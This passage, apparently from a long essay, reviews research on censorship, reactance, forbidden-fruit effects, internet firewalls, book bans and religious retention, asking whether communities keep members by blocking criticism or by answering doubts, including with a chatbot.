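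The experimenter then announced that he could not play the speech because an organisation had objected, either the YM-YWCA, a Christian youth organisation that students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing political group that they disliked. Some students also heard that the organisation had just completed a two-year study of the subject, which made it look like an expert. Afterwards a second experimenter, who did not know which version the students had heard, asked for their opinions in what he presented as a separate survey. A control group gave its opinions while still expecting to hear the speech.

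The table gives average attitudes on a scale from 1 (agree with the speech) to 21 (disagree).

| Who blocked the speech | Police speech (students disagreed beforehand) | Dormitory speech (students agreed beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 16.44 | 7.21 |
| **Liked expert** | 17.52 | 5.00 |
| **Liked non-expert** | 12.42 | 4.86 |
| **Disliked expert** | 10.95 | 5.42 |
| **Disliked non-expert** | 11.50 | 4.99 |

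In seven of the eight censored conditions, students agreed with the speech more than the control group did. When the John Birch Society blocked the police speech, students who would otherwise have opposed it ended up near the middle of the agreement scale without hearing the argument. Students in these seven conditions also wanted to hear the speech. On a scale from 1 (very much) to 21 (very little), their desire to hear it averaged between 4.8 and 5.9, compared with 10.5 among students who expected to hear the dormitory speech.

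The exception was the police speech blocked by a liked expert. Desire to hear it averaged 13.9, significantly weaker than in the control group. Attitudes ended up about one point further from the speech's position, though this could be due to chance. The students in this condition also liked the YM-YWCA as much as the control group did, while students in the other three conditions where it acted as censor liked it less.

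### A trusted censor and a hostile message

The exception resembles a respected elder blocking a website that attacks the faith. The members like him, think he knows doctrine, and already reject the website's claims. If the result carried over, his ban would make them less curious without weakening their belief or their regard for him.

A member with doubts, however, may already half agree with the website. When students agreed with the speech beforehand, a liked expert's ban pushed them further towards it, just as the other bans did. The neutral students in the 1973 experiment also moved towards a speech that a liked group had blocked, although nobody had presented that group as an expert. So a trusted leader's ban may work best on the members who have the fewest doubts. Hans Mattsson, who did have doubts, ignored his church's order not to discuss its history.

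The ban may also lower doubting members' opinion of the leader, and with it their trust in the church's chatbot.

All this rests on one condition of one experiment, which is weak evidence. Only six small groups of students took part in that condition, and results varied enough between groups that the true change in attitude could plausibly be anything from about three points away from the speech to about one point towards it. Neither theory had predicted the pattern. Balance theory implies that a liked expert should also have turned students against the dormitory speech, but this did not happen.

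The experiment also used only one speech that students disagreed with, so the exception may have been specific to police rather than true of disagreement in general. The expert organisation said it was holding the speech back only until it had analysed its results, and students may have accepted this ban because it was temporary and came with an explanation. Worchel and colleagues doubt that explanations matter, since students in this condition thought no better of the YM-YWCA's reason than students in the comparable condition did. But that is a weak test, and it doesn't address whether students accepted the ban because it was temporary.

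The effects in the other police conditions are also suspiciously large, at 4.0 to 5.5 points on a scale with 20 steps, or 20 to 27 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It is hard to believe that a speech nobody heard is more persuasive than GPT-4 Turbo's tailored arguments against conspiracy theories, which lowered belief by 12 to 17 points. Small experiments often overestimate effects, and some students may have guessed the survey's purpose despite the second experimenter.

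A replication would help to settle this, but nobody appears to have repeated the 1975 experiment in its original form. Ng, Kermani and Lalonde (2015), in *Cultural Differences in Psychological Reactance*, ran a more modern test with 294 students in Canada. The students read a passage in favour of censoring social media, attributed either to a first-year student or to the Canadian government. Iranian Canadians reported more reactance when they thought the government had written it (4.95 against 4.32 on a seven-point scale). Among European and East Asian Canadians the source made no significant difference, perhaps because they did not expect the censorship to happen. The study measured irritation at a proposal, not whether people agree more with something they cannot see.

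Even if the 1975 results are right, they don't give a value for r, the extra harm that objections do when they get past a filter, because the students never heard the forbidden speech. The results are more relevant to b, the share of objections that the filter stops, since people who badly want to read something will look for ways around a block. In the retention model's worked example, answering would lose fewer members each year than blocking if curiosity reduced b from 70% to below about 63%.

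### Warning labels and forbidden fruit

A second group of experiments tests the forbidden-fruit effect, in which people want something more because it is forbidden. Most concern age ratings and warning labels on films, games and music. The psychologist Brad Bushman ran several of the best known. In 1996 he and Angela Stack gave 360 college students one-paragraph descriptions of invented films, some with a warning label. The labels made violent films more attractive. He found a similar effect in 2006 with 900 people aged 9 to 77.

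*Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) summarises a 2003 meta-analysis by Bushman and Joanne Cantor, which found that labels put off children under eight but attracted older children and teenagers. The attraction grew until about the age of 22 and then declined. The average effect size was 0.25 among boys and men, but only 0.003 among girls and women. A religious community that relied on bans might therefore have the most trouble with its young men.

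But these experiments made the labels hard to miss. Bushman and Stack printed theirs in capitals between asterisks, next to a short description of a film that didn't exist. In a British study from 1992, students saw a list of nine rock albums and read that one was the only album "declared legally obscene in Great Britain". They ranked it higher than a control group did. When people have so little other information, their feelings about a film or an album can easily depend on the label.

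Gosselt and colleagues ran an experiment in conditions closer to those in a shop. They showed 657 Dutch pupils the covers of real but little-known DVDs and games, with the usual rating symbols at their usual size. The average attractiveness score was practically the same, between 6.00 and 6.02 out of 10, whether or not the symbols indicated that a pupil was too young. Symbols warning of violence, sex or bad language made the products slightly less attractive to pupils aged 9 to 11 (6.12 against 6.45) and had no significant effect on those aged 13 to 15. The researchers found no forbidden-fruit effect even among the 270 pupils who scored highest on both rebelliousness and thrill-seeking.

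Some pupils may not have noticed the symbols, though the younger ones' scores suggest that they did. More likely, the pupils had already learned most of what they wanted to know from the cover. An earlier study with real album covers also found that warning labels, if anything, made albums less attractive.

If prominence matters this much, a community would arouse more curiosity by denouncing a book from the pulpit than by leaving it out of the library. The Jehovah's Witnesses' rule against reading anything by apostates may also arouse less curiosity than a ban on a particular book, because it gives members no title to look for. No experiment has compared these kinds of ban. A rating symbol is also much weaker than a ban, since a pupil who sees one can often still get the game.

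### Claims that knowledge is forbidden

People often learn that information is forbidden from someone who wants them to believe it. *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes how Victoria Parker and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on Americans. In their first study, 1,000 liberals and conservatives rated headlines about the origins of COVID-19, alternative treatments and the risks of vaccines. Half saw neutral headlines, and the other half saw versions claiming that someone was hiding the truth and that "NO ONE is allowed to talk about" it.

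Liberals found the "forbidden" headlines less attractive and less believable than the neutral ones, while conservatives rated both versions highly. The claim of censorship therefore did not make the headlines noticeably more attractive to either group, contrary to a simple forbidden-fruit effect.

In a second study, 390 people imagined that these topics really were censored and said what they would conclude. Liberals mostly took censorship as a sign that the information was false or harmful, while conservatives mostly thought it meant powerful people were suppressing something valuable. This is some evidence against the view of Worchel and colleagues that people react to the loss of freedom whatever the censor's reasons. It fits better with Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, in which citizens ask why a ruler would hide something.

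The liberals' reaction is also the closest thing to support for the 1975 exception. They were probably already sceptical of the headlines and probably had more trust in the institutions that might have censored them. If so, they resemble members who trust their leaders and reject what critics say. But Parker and colleagues compared liberals with conservatives, who differ in many ways besides trust. The "forbidden" headlines also sounded like the work of cranks, which alone may have put liberals off.

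A third study tested how carefully 973 people read an invented article with figures on vaccine risk. Readers had to compare proportions to see that vaccination had not made severe symptoms more likely. Conservatives were more likely to conclude that it had if they read that the information was forbidden. Those who saw a neutral version mostly got the answer right, as did liberals in both conditions. A claim of censorship may therefore lead people to check a conclusion they like less carefully. A critic who advertises "what your church doesn't want you to know" could benefit from this effect among members who already have doubts, and a real ban would make his claim true. A community could also benefit by telling its members that the outside world suppresses its message.

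All the headlines suited conservatives better than liberals, so the results can't show how liberals would react to being told that something they wanted to believe had been censored.

### Commands and suggestions

Recent research on reactance is mostly about how people react to pushy messages. *Words that trigger*, a meta-analysis by Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), combined 35 sets of results on health messages, with 10,658 participants. The results broadly agreed with the theory but varied widely between studies, partly depending on participants' age and gender.

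Another meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), combined 33 studies and found a correlation of 0.20 between reactance and language that threatens people's freedom, such as "you must", compared with milder language. This effect is small, since a person who read the harsher message would feel more reactance than a person who read the milder one about 61% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%.

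Threatening language had a correlation of 0.21 with anger. Anger had a correlation of −0.23 with persuasion, and critical thoughts had a correlation of −0.18 with persuasion. If threatening language affected persuasion only by making people angry, its effect would be about −0.05 (0.21 × −0.23), which is too small to matter much for a single message. It could matter more if a member heard the same tone every week.

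These meta-analyses cover the wording of messages, not censorship. A reader who dislikes being told she must get vaccinated can still refuse, whereas a filter takes the choice away. So the small effects of wording don't prove that bans have small effects. They do mean that the large body of research on reactance doesn't prove that bans usually backfire.

A chatbot that tells a doubting member what she must believe could provoke some reactance too, but its makers can easily avoid much of it. Rosenberg and colleagues recommend mild language and a reminder at the end that the choice is the reader's own, though they warn that the reminder can backfire when the message is already mild. They also report that people feel more threatened by experts and authorities than by people like themselves, which suggests that a chatbot might do better to sound like a fellow member than like an elder. This finding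 is in some tension with the 1975 exception, in which expertise seemed to make a liked censor's ban acceptable.

### Hidden bans and permanent bans

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants about the ban or the label, but real censors often tell nobody. According to reactance theory, a person must know about a freedom before she can resent losing it, so a filter she never notices should arouse no reactance. The child in Shlegeris's scenario, who never hears of evolution, would not feel that anyone had taken anything from her.

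Hiding a ban delays the problem, and may make it worse if members later discover the ban and feel betrayed. The experiments can't show how strong that reaction is, because no participants found out about a ban late. To measure it, researchers could remove an article from a reading list without telling participants, reveal the removal a month later, and then let them read the article. A comparison group would read it from the start.

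Laboratory bans are also short. The students in the 1975 experiment gave their opinions straight after learning of the ban, whereas a religious rule or a national firewall can last for decades. People may get used to a long ban. Rosenberg and colleagues describe how people who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom can stop trying, a state close to learned helplessness. They cite research in which people were more motivated to regain a freedom when doing so seemed moderately difficult than when it seemed impossible. A filter that members can get around with some effort may therefore provoke them more than one they cannot get around.

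Repeated restrictions could also have the opposite effect. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a recent proposal that two threats in close succession can make people more sensitive to the next one. The Canadian study gives some support to the idea that experiencing censorship has lasting effects. About 55% of the Iranian Canadians had experienced censorship, compared with 36% of the European Canadians and 23% of the East Asian Canadians, and this experience partly explained their stronger reaction to the government. But most of the Iranian Canadians had moved from Iran to Canada, where they could object freely. People who stayed in Iran may have reacted differently.

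People can also give up on a freedom without believing what the censor wants. A member who has stopped trying to get round the filter may still have the doubts that made her try, but her leaders would see only that she had stopped. A child who grows up behind the filter might never think of reading books from outside as something she could do. She would feel no reactance, but she would also have had no practice in answering objections.

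## Field studies of bans and blocked content

China has filtered the internet nationally since 2003. Its Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube, the BBC and the New York Times. It isn't hard to get past with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. In 2015, even the best VPNs cost only about $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. Yet in a survey that year, only about 5% of city residents said they got round the firewall. The others may have found it too much trouble, or they may not have wanted to visit the blocked sites.

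### Free access for students in Beijing

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) gave students free access to the uncensored internet and recorded what they did with it. (The final version, Chen and Yang (2019), reports the same main results.) They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities without mentioning censorship, set aside 331 who already had a VPN or similar tool, and randomly divided the other 1,476. About two thirds got a fast VPN for 18 months, and the rest formed a control group.

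About two thirds of each group were also encouraged to read foreign news during the first four months. For the first two months, they received newsletters that described blocked news sites and pointed out that these sites covered sensitive events differently. Over the next two months, they received four short quizzes, with $2.50 for each correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

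Of the students who received the VPN without encouragement, 55% activated it, whereas 86% of students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated that within a week. About a quarter of those who activated the VPN hardly used it, and of the rest, fewer than 5% visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. These figures imply that at most about six of the 313 students in this group became regular readers of foreign news sites. The active users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Chen and Yang could not see what the students looked at on those four sites, but the students spent no more time on foreign websites in weeks with a lot of sensitive news.

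The quizzes increased reading, but the newsletters had no visible effect. While the quizzes ran, encouraged students who had activated the VPN read the New York Times for 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the payments stopped, and read much more when a big story broke that Chinese media would not cover, such as the Panama Papers leak about offshore wealth. When the free subscription ended, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it, while fewer than 1% of the control group bought one.

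The students probably weren't avoiding foreign news sites out of ignorance or fear, since the newsletters didn't send them there but $2.50 was enough to change their minds. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would learn, though they can't rule out that the quizzes just created a habit. So the firewall worked partly because people did not look for what it blocked, and Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look."

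A religious community might find this reassuring, since most of its members may never look for critics even if every website is open. The newsletters are also relevant to k, the extra exposure to objections that answering causes in the retention model. If students did not visit foreign news sites after reading about them, a chatbot that names a critical historian may not send many members to his books, although one that explains his objection in full has already exposed them to it. But the firewall could itself have caused the low demand, because people who have never read a source can't easily judge its worth. The experiment doesn't show how curious people would be if nothing had ever been blocked.

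### What reading did to beliefs

Chen and Yang surveyed the students again in April 2017, about a year after the last quiz. The table compares students who had received both the VPN and the encouragement with those in the control and VPN-only groups.

| Question | Difference among encouraged students with a VPN |
|---|---|
| Trust in the central government (0 to 10) | 1.6 points lower |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance (0 to 10) | 1.3 points lower |
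| Satisfaction with its political performance (0 to 10) | 1.3 points lower |
| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 0.9 percentage points lower |
| Plans to apply to a graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points more common |

Trust fell by 21%, which implies an average of about 5.8 out of 10, down from 7.4. These students had become more critical of the government, but most had not turned against it, and they were no more likely to report joining protests. Chen and Yang also estimate that, on the median question, about 45% of students who had not held the more critical view adopted it if they actively used the VPN.

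The answers were probably sincere. At the start, the researchers asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government. They gave the other half a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody's opinion of the government could be identified. The estimated share without complete trust was 69% by the direct method and 70% by the indirect one.

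Students who began with the most favourable view of the government changed the most. That should worry a community that relies on its most loyal members to withstand outside material, although these students' views also had more room to become less favourable, and Chen and Yang advise caution in comparing subgroups. Encouraged students moved towards the outlook of the newspaper they were reading, which did not always make their beliefs more accurate. They became slightly too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market, and their forecasts of American growth moved further from the true figure.

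Their beliefs stayed changed for a year, but they were still reading the foreign press for most of that time, so the experiment can't show whether the old beliefs would have returned if they had lost access again. It also can't separate the effect of the articles from that of discovering how much the government had hidden. Almost all the students already knew that China censors the internet, but those who read the foreign press came to think that domestic media were more heavily censored, and trusted them less. This could be part of r, the extra harm an objection does when it gets past a filter.

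The students passed on little of what they learned. When a student who read foreign news knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. News of the Panama Papers spread further. Among students who had received neither a VPN nor encouragement, 78% knew about the papers if a roommate had received both, compared with 56% if none had. Effects on roommates' beliefs were mixed. In a simulation, giving every student free access raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points, but adding the encouragement raised it to 98%.

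The participants were students at selective universities, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey, at similar rates in each group. Outside media don't always weaken support for a regime. Chen and Yang cite research finding that East Germans who could watch West German television became more supportive of the East German government.

### The day China blocked Instagram

Blocking something people already use can instead lead them to evade censorship. On 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram without warning. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, tracked users through posts tagged with a location in mainland China. They found that 53% kept posting, which they could do only by getting round the firewall. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in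 China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people evaded the firewall to keep using Instagram. The Open Technology Fund points out that these people could have downloaded a VPN earlier, but most did so only when they lost something they wanted.

Once people had a VPN, they could also open everything else that China blocked. New Twitter accounts rose by more than 600% that day. The new users were not dissidents, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. At first they posted less about Hong Kong politics than established users did, but they began to catch up by the second day. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also received about 160,000 extra views, many of them on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Chinese leaders.

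Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Instagram itself lost users in China. People reached the other material because they wanted to keep sharing photographs, and they didn't need to be angry at the censors or interested in politics.

The 160,000 extra page views among 8 to 16 million people amount to only one or two views per hundred people. The count covers only one day and some of the blocked pages, so total exposure was certainly higher. But most new VPN users may still never have read anything political, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Beijing experiment, in which students with a VPN ignored the news. The block mattered politically because so many people got round it at once.

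Some of them stayed interested. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, the Twitter users discussing him included about three times as many people who had joined in the week after the block as people who had joined in an average week before it. But about six times as many people as usual had joined in the week after the block, so each was roughly half as likely to discuss him as someone who had joined in an average earlier week.

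A church that blocked a large video site because critics post there would also block the music and cooking lessons its members watch. Suppose 53% of the site's users in the church got round the filter, as in China, and the rest stopped watching. Members would then meet more objections in total than before only if those who got round the filter met, on average, more than about 1.9 times as many as they used to (1 ÷ 0.53). That could happen if the VPN they used also gave them access to a forum of former members, but the Chinese figures are not evidence that it usually would.

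Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and punishment for evasion is unlikely. A church might be able to threaten members with expulsion for evading its filter, but only if it could catch them. Because the researchers recorded posts, downloads and page views, they don't know whether anyone trusted the government less afterwards.

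### Fear, friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who also co-wrote the Instagram study, distinguishes three ways of controlling information in her 2018 book *Censored*. Fear means threatening to punish people for reading or spreading the information. Friction means making it slower, more expensive or more awkward to reach, for example by slowing down a website. Flooding means putting out so much other material that people never get to the information.

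Fear works only on people who know about the threat, so a censor who uses it has to announce what is off limits. Friction needs no announcement, and a reader who waits ten seconds for a page may blame her connection and open something else. She has no clear sign that anyone is hiding information from her, so she has little reason to feel reactance. Roberts told Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, that most internet users are impatient, so making information slightly harder or easier to reach can strongly affect what they read. But a visible ban shows people that the government has something to hide and gives them a reason to look for a way round it.

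China has made some services that many people rely on harder to use. After a dispute in 2010, it slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. Hobbs and Roberts suggest that the slowdown may have been an attempt to wean people off Google before they had a reason to get a VPN. According to Roberts, the government aims its explicit threats mostly at journalists and others who pass information on, so ordinary readers rarely face them.

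Religious communities can use fear, friction and flooding. A rule that members must shun anyone who reads apostates relies on fear, and a church phone with a clumsy browser relies on friction. A week full of meetings, study materials and approved videos works much like flooding, because it leaves less time for anything else. A chatbot that answers doubts could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. If a member can get a friendly reply in five seconds, she may never open the second page of search results. The chatbot would then reduce her exposure to objections as well as refute some of them, and k in the retention model could be negative. Leaders might credit the chatbot's arguments with a result that came from its convenience.

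Making information slow or difficult to reach does not stop people who want it enough. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) found that the pandemic led people to seek information about the crisis, which also exposed them to unrelated sensitive material. A believer whose child is dying might search just as persistently for an answer about suffering, despite a slow connection.

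### The European ban on Russian state media

The European Union's highly visible ban on the Russian state outlets Russia Today and Sputnik took effect on 2 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. It covered all their channels, including those online. In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025) analysed 677,780 tweets by 146,633 users and used an AI model to classify each as pro-Russian, anti-Russian or neutral. They compared the change in tweets within the EU with the change in countries outside it, where the outlets remained available. This removes the effect of events that influenced both groups equally, such as news from the front.

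The ban reduced pro-Russian tweets per user by 10.9% on days when users were active. The drop was largest among people who had been directly connected to the banned accounts. Other prolific posters of pro-Russian material did not post more of it to fill the gap. The most popular of them posted less, and their pro-Russian posts seem to have received about a third fewer likes, replies and retweets.

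Caesmann and colleagues explain this by saying that the outlets had supplied topics for others to post about. After the ban, pro-Russian tweets from the EU each covered fewer topics and matched less closely what the two outlets were promoting that day. Ordinary supporters could still post freely, but they had to find their own arguments. Similarly, if a community blocked a popular podcast by former members, doubting members might have fewer new objections to pass on to their friends. The same reasoning also supports answering doubts with a chatbot, which can give loyal members arguments to repeat.

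But removing the two outlets left almost nine tenths of the pro-Russian tweets in place. The tweets are also weak evidence of belief, because someone who posts less about Russia may have changed her mind or may just no longer have links to share.

To measure how the ban affected opinions of the EU, Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in the EU and told a random half about the ban. Those people rated the EU about 0.1 standard deviations lower on upholding free speech and independent media. The effect is small, and statistically significant only at the 10% level. It came from people who placed themselves in the political centre, while those on the left and right did not react negatively. A religious community that bans content might similarly lose some goodwill among its moderate members. But these ratings don't show whether anyone became more sympathetic to Russia.

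### Banned books in American libraries

The Streisand effect appears in American libraries. School districts and public libraries have removed hundreds of titles since 2021, mostly books on race, gender and sexuality. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) uses lending records from 38 states, from January 2021 to June 2022, to compare the 25 most frequently targeted titles with 349 other books that people had borrowed about as often. After the first ban on a title, its loans rose by 12% relative to the other books.

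Readers in both Republican and Democratic states borrowed the banned books more often after the bans. Loans rose by 11.2% in states with no bans, and by more in the state where a ban took place. Records from Seattle's public library suggest that children, whom many of the bans aim to protect, were part of the increase. Readers under 18 there borrowed more of these books after bans in other states.

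The entire increase came from books by lesser-known authors, and books that got a lot of attention on Twitter gained more than others. The simplest explanation is that the bans publicized books few people had heard of, though curiosity about forbidden things may also have contributed.

Other bans may not have the same effect. The 25 titles were a small and unusually famous part of the 468 banned books in the data. Most of the others were removed in batches of eight or more titles and received much less press coverage. The bans were also local, so a pupil whose school removed a book could usually find it in a public library or a shop. Because the records contain only state totals, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can't tell whether fewer pupils read the book in the schools that banned it. They also caution that a nationwide ban might have a different effect.

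### Why some bans backfire

The four main cases differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Blocked material | Visibility | Suddenness | Demand beforehand | Ease of getting round the block | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign news in China** | Widely known, rarely discussed | In place for years | Very low | Easy with a VPN | Reading and beliefs |
| **Instagram in China** | Obvious to every user | Overnight | High and habitual | Easy with a VPN | Posts, downloads and page views |
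| **Russian state media in the EU** | Publicly announced | Almost overnight | Concentrated among certain users | Possible with a VPN | Posts, plus opinions of the EU |
| **Books in American libraries** | National news | Spread over months | Often low | Very easy | Loans and sales |

Visibility and suddenness aren't enough to make a ban backfire, since the European ban had both and pro-Russian posting still fell. The Instagram block took away something people used every day, and the library bans introduced readers to books they hadn't known about. The European ban probably had less of both effects, since few Europeans relied on Russia Today and many had already heard of it. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four cases. The European data also would not include someone who watched Russia Today through a VPN and never tweeted about it.

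Of these studies, only Chen and Yang's measured how reading blocked material changed people's beliefs. The students in their experiment still had the domestic press, but nobody gave them the government's reply when they read something troubling in the New York Times. An AI that discussed each article with them from the government's side might have prevented some of the loss of trust, but the experiment didn't test this.

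None of the four cases involves a religious community either. The closest historical evidence is on the Catholic Church's censorship during the Counter-Reformation, its campaign against Protestantism in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Caesmann and colleagues cite two studies which found that this censorship limited the spread of Protestant ideas. The censorship also slowed the spread of other knowledge and drew talented people into work the censors approved of. But printed books took weeks to cross Europe, and readers had to find someone willing to smuggle in a banned one.

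## Surveys and observation of communities that shield or answer their members

If blocking keeps people in a religion, groups that restrict outside content or contact should lose fewer of the people raised in them. Surveys can check whether they do, but are much worse at showing why. For the Religious Landscape Study, the largest recent source, the Pew Research Center asked 36,908 American adults in 2023 and 2024 which religion they grew up in and which they have now. Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) report the resulting retention rates in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*

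Other sources cover stricter groups. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* says that typically 85% or more of Amish young people join the church. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates that 13.3% of Israelis aged 20 to 64 who grew up ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) have left that sector. *Did You Know?*, a page on Watchtower Documents, a site critical of Jehovah's Witnesses, quotes Pew's 2007 survey about them.

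| Group | Share who stay | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Ultra-Orthodox Jews, Israel** | 87% | Adults who grew up in the sector and have not left |
| **Amish** | 85% or more | Young people who join the church |
| **Hindus, US** | 82% | Adults who still identify with their childhood religion |
| **Muslims, US** | 77% | Same |
| **Jews, US** | 76% | Same |
| **Protestants, US** | 70% | Same |
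| **Catholics, US** | 57% | Same |
| **Latter-day Saints, US** | 54% | Same |
| **Buddhists, US** | 45% | Same |
| **Jehovah's Witnesses, US** | 37% | Same, but in 2007 |

Two of the strictest groups rank at the top for keeping their children in the faith, but a third, the Jehovah's Witnesses, ranks at the bottom. The Witnesses forbid members to read anything by apostates, so a strict rule about reading doesn't guarantee that a group keeps its children. American Hindus have no comparable rule, yet they stay at nearly the same rate as young Amish people join their church.

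### Membership without belief, and belief without membership

All these figures measure membership or identity. Alper and colleagues found that 64% of Americans who still identify with their childhood religion call believing its teachings an extremely or very important reason. The other 36% may well believe too, but they don't give belief as a major reason for staying. Jews who stayed were more likely to mention liking the traditions (60%) and the sense of community (57%). Retention figures also depend on who is counted. JTA, a Jewish news agency, notes that an earlier survey found higher Jewish retention because it still counted people who no longer called themselves Jewish by religion but identified as Jewish in other ways.

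People who leave a strict religious group don't always lose their faith. Of the Israelis who had left the ultra-Orthodox sector, 64% called themselves religious or very religious. If everyone who stayed still believed, about 95% of those who grew up ultra-Orthodox would still be religious in this broad sense (the 86.7% who stayed plus 64% of the 13.3% who left), but some who stayed probably don't believe. The Israel Democracy Institute found that women leave later than men, and suggests that they conceal or delay the decision because the community punishes women more harshly for leaving.

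Groups also lose members by expelling them. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* describes how Quaker communities in nineteenth-century America lost young people who left on their own and others whose meetings disowned them for breaking the rules. A strict community can therefore lose members by enforcing its bans, even if the people it expels still hold its beliefs.

### Why blocking can't take the credit

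Amish and ultra-Orthodox communities do much more than restrict what members read. Their children attend the community's own schools, many speak its language at home, and most of their relatives are members. Someone who leaves may have few qualifications for outside work. Any of these things could keep people in even if they were free to read anything. Stein, Corcoran and colleagues (2020), in *Congregational Cohesion, Retention, and the Consequences of Size Reduction*, traced family ties within one Amish church over time because they regard social networks as key to understanding who stays.

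Even among ordinary Americans, the household a child grows up in makes a large difference to whether they keep their religion. Alper and colleagues scored childhood households by attendance at services, religious activities at home, how often parents talked about religion, and how religious people said the household was. Among adults from the most religious households, 82% had kept their childhood religion, compared with 47% from the least religious. Nearly all Amish and ultra-Orthodox children grow up in households that would score at the top, so the Amish figure of 85% is probably best compared with 82% rather than with the average of about 65% for all Americans raised in a religion. The three-point gap leaves little room for an effect of blocking, although the two figures measure different things and people who have left may remember their upbringing as less religious than it was.

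Shunning makes leaving harder. *What Happens to Those Who Exit Jehovah's Witnesses*, based on interviews with ten former members, reports lasting harm to their mental health, job prospects and satisfaction with life. Yet few people raised as Witnesses stay, so neither shunning nor a ban on hostile reading seems to be enough to keep them.

One reason may be that many Witness parents are converts. Pew Research Center's *America's Changing Religious Landscape* reports that 65% of the Witnesses in its 2014 survey grew up outside the group. Their children are likely to have grandparents and cousins who aren't Witnesses, and parents who remember another way of life. There is a similar pattern in Israel, where Tablet's *Finding a New Path* cites an estimate that about 25% of the children of newly observant parents stop being Haredi, or ultra-Orthodox. Among people from Hasidic families, who follow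 dynasties of rabbis, 5.4% have left the Haredi sector, compared with 8.6% in the "Lithuanian" stream, which centres on Talmud study, and 26.4% in the Sephardi stream, whose families mostly came from the Middle East and North Africa. Many of the Sephardim who left had parents who joined as adults, but about 20% leave even from long-established Sephardi families, so conversion isn't the whole explanation.

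Comparing stricter and milder branches of one religion removes some of these differences. *Amish Population Pyramids* (2022) looks at three Amish affiliations in Holmes County, Ohio. The age structures of the Old Order and Andy Weaver churches imply rapid growth, while the New Order's implies slower growth. The study suggests that separation from the outside world may explain the difference. But age structure depends on how many children families have as well as how many of those children stay.

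### Internet use and leaving religion

Another approach is to test whether individuals who spend more time online are more likely to have left their religion, without considering their communities' rules. Downey (2014), in *Religious affiliation, education and Internet use*, used answers from 8,951 Americans in the General Social Survey between 2000 and 2010 to estimate the odds that a person had any religion, holding constant whether they grew up with one, their income, education and year of birth.

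Among people who grew up in a religion, those who used the web for two to seven hours a week had 0.82 times the odds of still having one compared with those who used it less, and those who used it for more than seven hours had 0.58 times the odds. In Downey's example of a college graduate born in 1970, using the web for more than seven hours a week lowers the chance of having a religion from 88% to 81%. Among the 686 people who grew up without religion, internet use made no reliable difference, though the sample was small.

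He then recalculated everyone's chances of having a religion as if nobody used the internet. By this estimate, about 5.1 million more Americans would have had one in 2010 (plausible range 1.8 to 7.2 million). That is 20% of the decline in affiliation since the 1980s, compared with 5% for the growth in college education.

These numbers depend on the assumption that internet use causes people to leave their religion. Downey admits that an association doesn't prove this, but argues that it is hard to see why losing one's religion would make someone start using the internet. He also argues that any third factor causing both would have to have been new and growing in the 1990s and 2000s, as the internet was.

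Both arguments are weaker than they look. Someone who has stopped attending church has free time on Sundays and may go online to find people who think as she does. A third factor also doesn't have to be new. Suppose curious people have always been more likely to leave their religion and also started using the internet sooner. The survey would then show the same association among individuals even if the internet had no effect on anyone's faith, and the national decline would have some other cause. The third factor has to be growing only if it must also explain the decline.

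McClure (2015), in *Tinkering with Technology and Religion in the Digital Age*, found a similar association in a 2010 Baylor University survey. Each step up a five-step scale of daily hours online, from under one hour to more than ten, was associated with 29% lower odds of having a religion. For someone with a 90% chance of having one, a step up would correspond to a chance of about 86%. McClure controlled for political party and television viewing, which Downey did not. He did not control for religious upbringing, so some of the unaffiliated internet users may never have had a religion to leave.

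He also asked whether people thought all religions equally true, a question that measures belief more directly than affiliation does. Those who spent more time online were slightly more likely to think so, by 0.19 points per step on a seven-point range. Attendance at services showed no reliable link with internet use, but McClure compared people with the same affiliation. If the internet had led someone to leave religion, this comparison would have attributed her absence from services to having no religion.

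Later work still leaves the cause uncertain. *Modding my religion*, another Baylor thesis, again finds that people who use the internet more are more likely to be atheists or unaffiliated. McClure's results weren't published in a journal until 2017, and he told PsyPost that "technology moves faster than academia." His respondents answered when few people carried a smartphone and nobody could discuss their doubts with a capable chatbot.

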